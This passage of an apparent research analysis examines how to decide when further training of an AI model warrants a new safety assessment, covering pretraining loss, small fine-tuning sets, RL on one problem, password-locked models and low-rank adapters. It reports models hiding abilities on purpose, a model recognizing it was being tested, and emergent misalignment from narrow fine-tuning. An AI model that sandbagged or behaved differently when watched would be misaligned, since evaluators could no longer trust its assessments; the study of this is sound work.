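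Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, lists some ways to do this. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the evaluation text drift from that of the training text. Each can make the loss look worse without weakening the model after RL, and the developer would lose little money because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer that wanted to look worse on a capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie.

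The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier RL, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

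Neither company defends using raw compute instead. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that figure includes all the compute that California's SB 53 counts, those models fall below the law's threshold.

### Replies to the proposal

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports tracking perplexity but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), he points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and reasoning.

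In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's perplexity and its release date, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace remained when pretraining strength was held constant (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. Developers under a cap would presumably also put more effort into post-training than the developers of these models did.

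The capability gained per unit of loss reduction doesn't look stable either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In its account of their analysis, 机器之心 notes that the capability index did not speed up as much. A commenter, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's Shortform* that loss fell faster because two years of delayed pretraining improvements arrived together. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which led Toby Ord to suggest that newer models look better partly because they train on more code. Ivanov's open-model results were similar on web text and code, which is some evidence against this.

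Differences in how models split text into tokens also distort comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. With 20% more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.90 becomes 0.75 even though the model predicts no better. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-4 and the model with the mathematical results. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was not hard.

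In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman expects that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable.

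This debate is about when to stop building stronger models. Some of the objections matter less for deciding when to reassess a model that keeps training, because a developer who compares successive versions of one model normally keeps the same tokenizer and can keep the same test documents. The neglect of RL matters more. Pretraining loss describes the base model and stays fixed however much RL follows, so a trigger based on it would never fire for a model that the developer retrains only with RL. If the developer instead continues pretraining on new text, loss is sensible to watch and takes little compute to measure, though the changes may be tiny. The 0.09% reduction estimated earlier for 150 days of routine training would lower a loss of 0.904 by less than 0.001.

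Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index is the important addition for a reassessment trigger, but it brings back the problem of having to test a model before knowing whether to reassess it. Kaplan's point about gaming is also weaker here, because a developer has commercial reasons to score well on public benchmarks but none to score well on an internal test of dangerous skills, where a low result lets it avoid a full assessment. A developer could get a low result without lying. Anthropic accidentally left basic elicitation techniques out of some of its own tests, and a test like that would produce a low multiple of effective compute even if the arithmetic was correct. Kaplan's proposal to place independent evaluators inside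 the companies would help if they can rerun the tests as well as check the conversion to effective compute.

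## Experiments in which small training sets changed performance

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 solved problems, the same number as in the worked example, and nearly doubled its score on a difficult mathematics exam. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a larger gain from 800 examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) doubled a small model's score on another test with RL on a single problem. These results are the main evidence against using an amount of training as a trigger.

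| Training | Model | Examples | Gradient steps | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (s1) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 315 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuning (LIMO) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 800 | About 190 | 79.4% | 95.6% |
| RL on one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | Up to about 16,000 | 36.0% | 73.6% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The first two rows start from the same model, but their starting scores differ because the teams tested it differently. The gap is wider on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. Before training, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% using the model's single most likely answer to each problem, while Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% by averaging four attempts. Ten points is a large difference between two tests of the same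 weights, but training raised the scores by more, 23 points in one study and 47 in the other.

Both tests have since become too easy for leading models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, already scored 97.9% on MATH500 and 83.8% on AIME 2024. The scores from the small-training-set experiments still show how much a little training can change a model's performance.

### A thousand solved problems

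Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly competition mathematics with some science, and used one of Google's Gemini models to write out reasoning and an answer for each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve and picked 1,000 of the rest, favouring long solutions and covering about 50 subject areas. A minority of the 1,000 came straight from sources they already trusted. Training on this set for five passes in batches of 16 took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

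The set contains 4.7 million tokens. Five passes over it used about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The developer in the worked example uses that much compute in 15 minutes of routine training. The model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

As controls, the researchers trained the same model on other selections from their pool and on the whole pool. These controls are more informative than the main result. The researchers also capped reasoning length for the trained models in this table, which changes some scores slightly.

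| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as much as training on the selected set, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. The choice of 1,000 training examples changed the score by up to seven problems. These comparisons are rough because the test has only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the full pool's advantage over the selected set runs from −13 to +20 points. The evenly spread set, however, scored at least 10 points below the selected set throughout its interval.

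The length limit on training examples mattered almost as much. When the researchers cut each example off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74% of them, the model scored 30.0% on AIME instead of 50.0%. It also reasoned for three times as long, apparently because it was trained on too few examples that reached an answer.

The team then raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without any training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software suppressed the stop marker and inserted the word "Wait", so the model kept reasoning and sometimes corrected itself.

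### Eight hundred, chosen more strictly

Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems down to the 2,125 that a strong reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models wrote solutions, which the researchers scored by length and by the frequency of words that suggest checking or exploring, such as "verify" and "perhaps". They then trained a model on the 800 highest-scoring solutions for 15 passes. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 16.5% to 63.3%, and its average over ten benchmarks, including Chinese school exams and university-level science, rose from 49.9% to 78.1%.

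They also fine-tuned the same starting model on two much larger public sets. The ten-test average reached 58.3% with 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, but fell to 32.3% with 100,000 from NuminaMath, well below the starting model's score. A trigger based on the number of examples would have fired for the NuminaMath run, which made the model worse, long before it fired for the run on the small set, which made the model much better.

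Within the same training recipe, accuracy did rise with the amount of data. The best 400 examples raised AIME accuracy by 41 points to 57.5%, and a set of 2,000 raised it to 69.6%. The gains shrank as the training set grew, as scaling studies predict, but most of the rise came before any plausible threshold for reassessment.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang and colleagues copied a single problem 128 times to fill a training batch and had the model attempt each copy eight times, so every round of RL produced 1,024 attempts at one question. One of the problems they used asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got everything right up to the last step, the cube root of 2,048. (The answer in the dataset, 12.8, is slightly off, since the true value rounds to 12.7.)

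In the best run, the MATH500 score rose to 73.6%, the same as after RL on 1,209 problems. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after RL on the larger set. *LIMR* (2025) reports that RL on 1,389 selected problems matches or beats RL on the full 8,523. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

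Training on one example can still involve a lot of computation, though. The longest runs lasted 2,000 rounds, or about two million attempts. Even if the average attempt used only a tenth of its 3,072-token limit, such a run would process more than 25 times as many tokens as s1. Each round contained eight gradient updates, so the same run could fairly be described as 2,000 steps or 16,000. The experiment is strong evidence against counting examples but weaker evidence against counting FLOP.

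But much of the gain came early. Training on one number-theory problem raised the MATH500 score to 64.0% after only 20 rounds. The best single problem, from geometry, needed 1,940 rounds to reach 74.4%, so the number-theory run achieved almost three-quarters of that gain in about 1% as many rounds.

The gain also depended heavily on the starting model. RL on the wind problem raised the six-test average by 17.8 points for a larger Qwen mathematics model, but by only 1.5 points for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised Llama's average by only 2.3 points, so its small gain was not due to a shortage of examples.

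### Wrong answers and random rewards

Some of these gains didn't require correct answers. Wang and colleagues replaced the answer to the wind problem with 929725, a number the model would practically never produce, so it received almost no reward. Its MATH500 score still reached 64.4%. When they removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the score reached 63.4%. Other researchers have since raised the scores of some Qwen models with rewards assigned at random.

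Training of this kind can't have taught the model which solutions are right. Wang and colleagues trace a large part of the improvement, both with one example and with the full set, to fixing formatting faults. For example, the untrained model sometimes repeated a stray word until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer.

The objection has limits, because the reward contributed something, at least for this model. In the same comparison, training with the answer from the dataset reached 74.8%, ten points more than training with the absurd answer. Training with 4, a wrong answer that the model could plausibly produce, reached only 57.0%.

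Gains from formatting create another problem for a reassessment trigger, because they can prompt a full assessment that might find little new. An evaluator who had read the untrained model's answers by hand, or prompted it better, would have found much of the mathematical ability already there. A trigger based on effective compute would still convert the jump from 36% to 64% into a very large compute multiple and require the assessment.

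### Models with a known hidden ability

It is hard to tell from a score whether training created an ability or brought out one the model already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities that their models had. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

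The researchers locked a model by fine-tuning it to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding task, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, including those locked with a different password.

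The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed lower however many there were. RL could recover most of the ability without good demonstrations if the model's first attempts were good enough to earn some reward.

Training on one demonstration takes far fewer steps and tokens than any usable threshold would. The locks are artificial, though. A developer adds them through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may remove them more easily than it would bring out an ability that pretraining left hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by locking models from the start of training, and the results were broadly similar. Their experiments establish how little training it can take to bring out an ability a model already has, but not that every ability that appears after a few examples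 was there before.

### Hundreds of attempts at the same problem

For ordinary models, researchers have tried to answer this question by giving the model many attempts at each problem before fine-tuning. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail the first time, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

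In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with more attempts, the models without RL caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version after 128 attempts. In a separate run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

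A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read through the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests. They conclude that RL, as currently practised, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and leaves the range of problems it can solve the same or narrower.

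Several later studies agree with at least part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The model before RL solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that their models sometimes solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts after RL. They describe a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In their account, RL changes how often the model chooses each strategy, which is enough to explain both the gains and the losses.

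*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 AIME problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. RL had raised the model's first-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. After RL, the model started every answer in nearly the same way, with the word "Alright". Forcing the pre-RL model to start with that word raised its success rate to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, with no change to its weights.

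The researchers then ran the two models side by side. They used the untrained model's output except at the about 4% of positions where the two models ranked different next tokens highest. At those positions, they used the trained model's token. The combination scored 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain.

RL had taught the model which tokens to change, and the trained model had to run at every step to identify them. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from the untrained model alone by making it favour its most probable solutions more strongly, but AIME scores did not rise. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the gain either. Most of the solution may have been latent in the untrained model, but making that model more confident was not enough to produce the right decisions at the turning points.

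*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that RL can take a model beyond what its base version could do when a curriculum controls the order or difficulty of the problems. The study of the 29 problems also concludes that long enough RL can modestly improve reasoning when the model has room for improvement. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the debate as unresolved. It suggests that RL mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

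Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and think longer training or practice in interactive tasks might change it. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters. The experiments are weak evidence about the far longer RL runs at leading developers.

The distinction also matters less for safety than it might seem from the debate. In the earlier example of a 20-step cyberattack, better reliability at each step raised the chance of success from 1% to 36%. Judged by pass@k, the model has learned nothing new, because it would probably have succeeded within a few hundred attempts before the improvement. But an assessment that relied on the 1% success rate would be out of date.

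### Leaked questions and borrowed compute

Pretraining text includes much of the public internet, so it may contain test questions and their answers. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with their tests, as did Ye and colleagues, but neither team could inspect Qwen's pretraining data. s1 scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, which took place before Qwen2.5 was released, but only 26.7% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the release.

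The drop looks suspicious, but part of it is probably due to a harder exam, since the score of DeepSeek's R1 also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%. Better evidence comes from a follow-up in which the same team kept the 1,000 questions, replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's, and trained again by the same procedure. The new model solved half of the 2025 problems. That exam didn't exist when pretraining ended, so leaked answers can't explain the result, and at least part of the ability is real.

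Leakage would also not justify missing a dangerous change. A benchmark is misleading if fine-tuning brings out a memorized answer to a mathematics problem, but hazardous information that fine-tuning brings out is dangerous even if the model had only memorized it.

The follow-up used the same questions and the same number of examples, but better solutions raised the 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Those solutions came from R1, which strengthens a different objection, that neither the 7 GPU-hours nor the European Commission's count would include the compute used to train R1.

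Part of the borrowed compute is easy to count. Gemini generated about 210 million tokens of reasoning for the original pool, nine times as many as s1 processed in training. If Gemini's model were the same size as Qwen's (Google hasn't published its size), counting all of that text would raise the total to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is four times the original figure but still only about an hour of routine training in the worked example. The compute used to train Gemini is far larger, but including it would make the count useless as a trigger, because a developer would cross any threshold by training on a single sentence from a strong model.

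Training on a stronger model's solutions may also give a model new abilities, as well as bring out those it already has. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. It solved more problems than the base model however many attempts each was allowed, which models trained with RL had not done. But DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, and it isn't clear that 1,000 can have the same effect.

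Muennighoff and colleagues believe that the model could already reason after pretraining and that their examples activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result the same way. In support of this view, only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct, so the model probably learned a way of working from them more than facts or methods. The view less easily explains why the model before fine-tuning couldn't match s1 even when it took the most common of 64 answers. But majority voting is a stricter test than pass@k, because a correct answer that appears only once in 64 attempts loses the vote.

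### Changes in behaviour

A full assessment also covers how a model tends to behave, and small training sets can change that without adding any skill. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow fault, such as computer code with undisclosed security holes, could make it give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Small rounds of fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Tests of skill, and any trigger based on them, could miss both changes.

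### Knowledge that pretraining left out

For all the models that improved so much from a few examples, pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics. Ye and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 800 examples. It has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining data was weaker, particularly in mathematics and code. After the same training, the older model scored 9.2% on AIME and 65.2% on MATH500, while the newer one scored 63.3% and 95.6%.

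This comparison is suggestive but not a clean test, because the two models had also had different post-training before Ye and colleagues trained them. Model size also mattered. After the same training, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached 2.5% on AIME, and one with 72 billion reached 68.3%.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of missing knowledge, because it removed text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data and so established what the models had not read. It then trained the models further to see whether the knowledge would come back, and they did not readily regain it over thousands of steps. By comparison, training s1 took 315 steps, and a password-locked model often needed only one demonstration.

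This protection may not be permanent. Models acquire knowledge in pretraining by training on enough text about a subject, and training on enough of it later would presumably have the same effect. A handful of examples in the right form may release an ability the model already has. Adding a body of knowledge that pretraining left out takes more training, because the developer has to supply the content, and a few examples can't contain much of it.

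### Releasing an ability or adding knowledge

The amount of training is therefore a more defensible trigger for reassessment when a model lacks knowledge than when it has a latent ability. Even for missing knowledge, the total is the wrong measure, because a developer who trains on a billion tokens a day could include ten million on a dangerous subject or none. A separate count for each sensitive subject would be more useful, though the developer would have to classify the training text.

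A more thorough initial assessment is the better remedy for latent ability. In an assessment like the one Anthropic's 1% allowance called for, evaluators fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of a dangerous task before they measure it. Greenblatt and colleagues point to this approach's main weakness: good demonstrations may not exist, because nobody can write them once the model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people testing it.

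A developer usually can't tell in advance which of the two cases applies. Failing to draw out an ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because better examples or a different opening word might have worked. A developer who filtered a subject out of pretraining has much stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, provided the filter worked and later training data didn't reintroduce the subject. Without a record of such filtering, it is safer to assume that a few good examples could raise a capable model's score, and that the developer won't be able to predict the increase from the training log.

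## Low-rank adapters and the size of a weight change

A developer could measure how many weights the training changed, how far they moved, or how differently the model now behaves, instead of counting compute or updates. With low-rank adapters, these measures can diverge widely from the compute and update counts, because the developer trains a tiny fraction of the model's parameters but still uses most of the compute that full fine-tuning would.

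### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters are the entries of large matrices by which the model multiplies its internal values. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of each matrix W. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant scaling factor. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the developer chooses a rank of 8. A then has 8 rows and 8,192 columns and reduces an input of 8,192 numbers to 8. B has 8,192 rows and 8 columns and expands those 8 numbers back to 8,192, which the model adds to the output of W. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

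| For this one matrix | Full fine-tuning | Rank-8 adapter | Adapter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 67.1 million | 131,072 | 0.2% |
| Multiply-adds per token | 201.3 million | 134.6 million | 67% |

Low-rank adapters reduce compute much less than they reduce the number of trained parameters, because training still has to run every token forward through W and carry derivatives back through it. Training skips only the calculation of derivatives for W's own entries, which accounts for a third of the usual 6N FLOP per token, so the total is slightly more than 4N.

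In the worked example, training an adapter on the 1,000 examples would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10¹⁹. The saving is proportionally smaller in RL, where the total falls from 10N to about 8N per token, because generating the text takes as much compute as before. Since training an adapter takes less compute per token, an outside modifier could train one on 7.5 trillion tokens before becoming, under the European Commission's one-third rule, the provider of a model originally trained on 15 trillion. With full fine-tuning, the limit would be 5 trillion.

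After training, the developer can keep the adapter separate or add γBA permanently to W. If the developer adds it, 131,072 trained numbers can alter all 67.1 million entries of W, so the number of changed weights can also differ from the number of trained parameters.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested how much a model can learn through an adapter compared with full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It used both full fine-tuning and adapters of ranks from 1 to 512, and tried a range of learning rates in each setting. High-rank adapters learned about as much per step as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters learned as quickly at first but then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

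Adapters worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, which is another reason not to compare step counts across methods. Their placement mattered too. An adapter with 0.25 billion parameters on the attention layers did worse than one with 0.24 billion on the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's parameters.

In RL on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the reward contains. If the model learns only whether each attempt was right, it gets at most one bit per attempt. Its experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 bits in each.

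By the same estimate, the rewards in DeepSeek's R1-Zero RL run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, because the model made 5.3 million attempts. Ordinary text contains around 1 bit per token that a model can't already predict, so the 4.7 million tokens in s1's training set could supply almost as much. Yet R1-Zero's RL took roughly 25,000 times as much compute as s1's fine-tuning, according to the estimates from Epoch AI and Khatri and colleagues.

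Small training sets would therefore count for more if measured in bits than in FLOP. But both figures are upper limits, and counting bits doesn't distinguish information about tone from information about chemistry.

### Thirteen parameters

An ordinary rank-1 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a far smaller adapter. It replaces A and B with fixed matrices calculated from W and trains only a short list of numbers that controls how the fixed parts combine. Every layer can share the same list, so the smallest possible adapter is a single number.

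They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems, with three passes over the set.

| Trained parameters | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another team, whose settings Morris and colleagues followed. Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion. Comparing these runs by step count would have treated them alike, which is roughly right given their scores. Their counts of trained parameters differ by a factor of almost 600 million.

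Such tiny adapters worked much less well for fine-tuning on written solutions than for RL. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training 13 parameters raised the score from 76% to 91% with RL but only to 83% with fine-tuning. Elsewhere the paper gives the model's GSM8K score before training as 88.2%, so the size of both gains is uncertain. Morris and colleagues suggest that in fine-tuning the model has to absorb every detail of a written solution, while the reward in RL separates the relevant details from the irrelevant ones.

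They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. This fits the evidence that a few examples can bring out an ability the model already has. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not apply to other skills.

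Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best performance, so a fixed threshold on trained parameters would protect less as models grew. Training more parameters can also make the result worse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), models trained with RL on hard mathematics problems scored 84.0% with 45 million trained parameters and 75.0% with 180 million. Those runs used a single random seed and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. Ordinary high-rank adapters collapsed entirely.

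### Large datasets and new knowledge

Adapters fall short when there is a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested this in programming and mathematics, with up to 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The adapted models learned less than fully fine-tuned ones but kept more of their earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, a model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617 on tests of those abilities, compared with 0.545 for a fully fine-tuned model. In mathematics, a model with an adapter of the same rank forgot nearly as much as a fully fine-tuned one. Thinking Machines Lab later found that a dataset too large for the adapter makes learning less efficient but doesn't stop it at a fixed level.

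Tan, Du and Feng (2026) directly measured how much adapters can store in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers.

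At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes. If each of 20 billion tokens of text contains 1 bit of new information, the adapter can memorize only 1/250 of that information. But 10 megabytes is enough for the plain text of more than a dozen novels, so an adapter's small size does little to prevent it from storing a short, dangerous body of knowledge. The model might still be unable to use what it had memorized. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) points out that an adapter that works well for a task won't necessarily store precise facts reliably.

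For storing new facts, the training method mattered more than the adapter's size. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data and trained the same adapter with fine-tuning and with RL. Fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. RL stored none, because the model had to guess a code before it could earn a reward. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most 10 of the 1,536 guesses were right.

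This was a small model on an artificial task, and longer RL or a more informative reward might store more. Still, the result suggests that a separate count of training text on sensitive subjects should focus on text the model trains on directly. RL with a right-or-wrong reward would probably add few new facts, unless the model could look up dangerous material during RL and was rewarded for answers that repeated it.

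### Weights that seem not to change

A developer who trains all the weights can still count how many of them changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5–96% of the weights had not changed. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Fine-tuning on text from other sources left only 6–15% unchanged.

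These changes were sparse but not low-rank. In four RL-trained models, the difference between the weight matrices before and after training had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so full RL training doesn't naturally produce the low-rank updates that an adapter imposes. When the researchers retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

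The share of weights that change is a less reliable measure for a trigger because it depends heavily on how the computer stores numbers. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate, one update moves the weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value might change only after 26 updates in the same direction.

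In their experiments, about 99% of weights looked the same after each step, although nearly all had a nonzero gradient. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. A count of changed weights after each short update would miss this accumulation, so a developer should compare the current weights with those from the last full assessment.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count on other models with a test designed for bfloat16. RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, and fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8%. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't attribute the pattern to rounding alone, because separate RL runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of its matrices. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that training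 in a more precise 32-bit format gave the same performance without any sparsity. A trigger based on the share of changed weights could therefore fire for one model and not for another that performs equally well, because they were trained in different number formats.

The share of weights left unchanged is also a poor measure of how long a model has trained. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, this share fell gradually and then settled near 80%. R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps and ended with a slightly higher share.

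### Distance and divergence

The distance between the old and new weights is a better measure of a change's size than the number of weights that changed. To calculate it, a developer can square each weight's change, add up the squares and take the square root. Unlike a step count, this distance reflects the learning rate and excludes updates that cancel each other out. It is also easy to calculate from stored weights, without running the model.

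However, a large movement in some directions may leave the model's answers alone, while a small one in others may alter them a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared measures of weight change with a measure of how much the model's outputs had changed, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The version that worked best, forward KL, is

KL(old‖new) = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

where the sum covers every possible next token, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the models agree exactly, the result is zero. The researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task.

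They wanted to predict forgetting, the fall in a model's scores on abilities it had before fine-tuning. In a small image-recognition experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs, while three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%.

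In the language-model experiments, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested its earlier abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. Forward KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Later studies found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher divergence often accompanied less forgetting on one biomedical dataset, but it had only six results for each combination of model and task.

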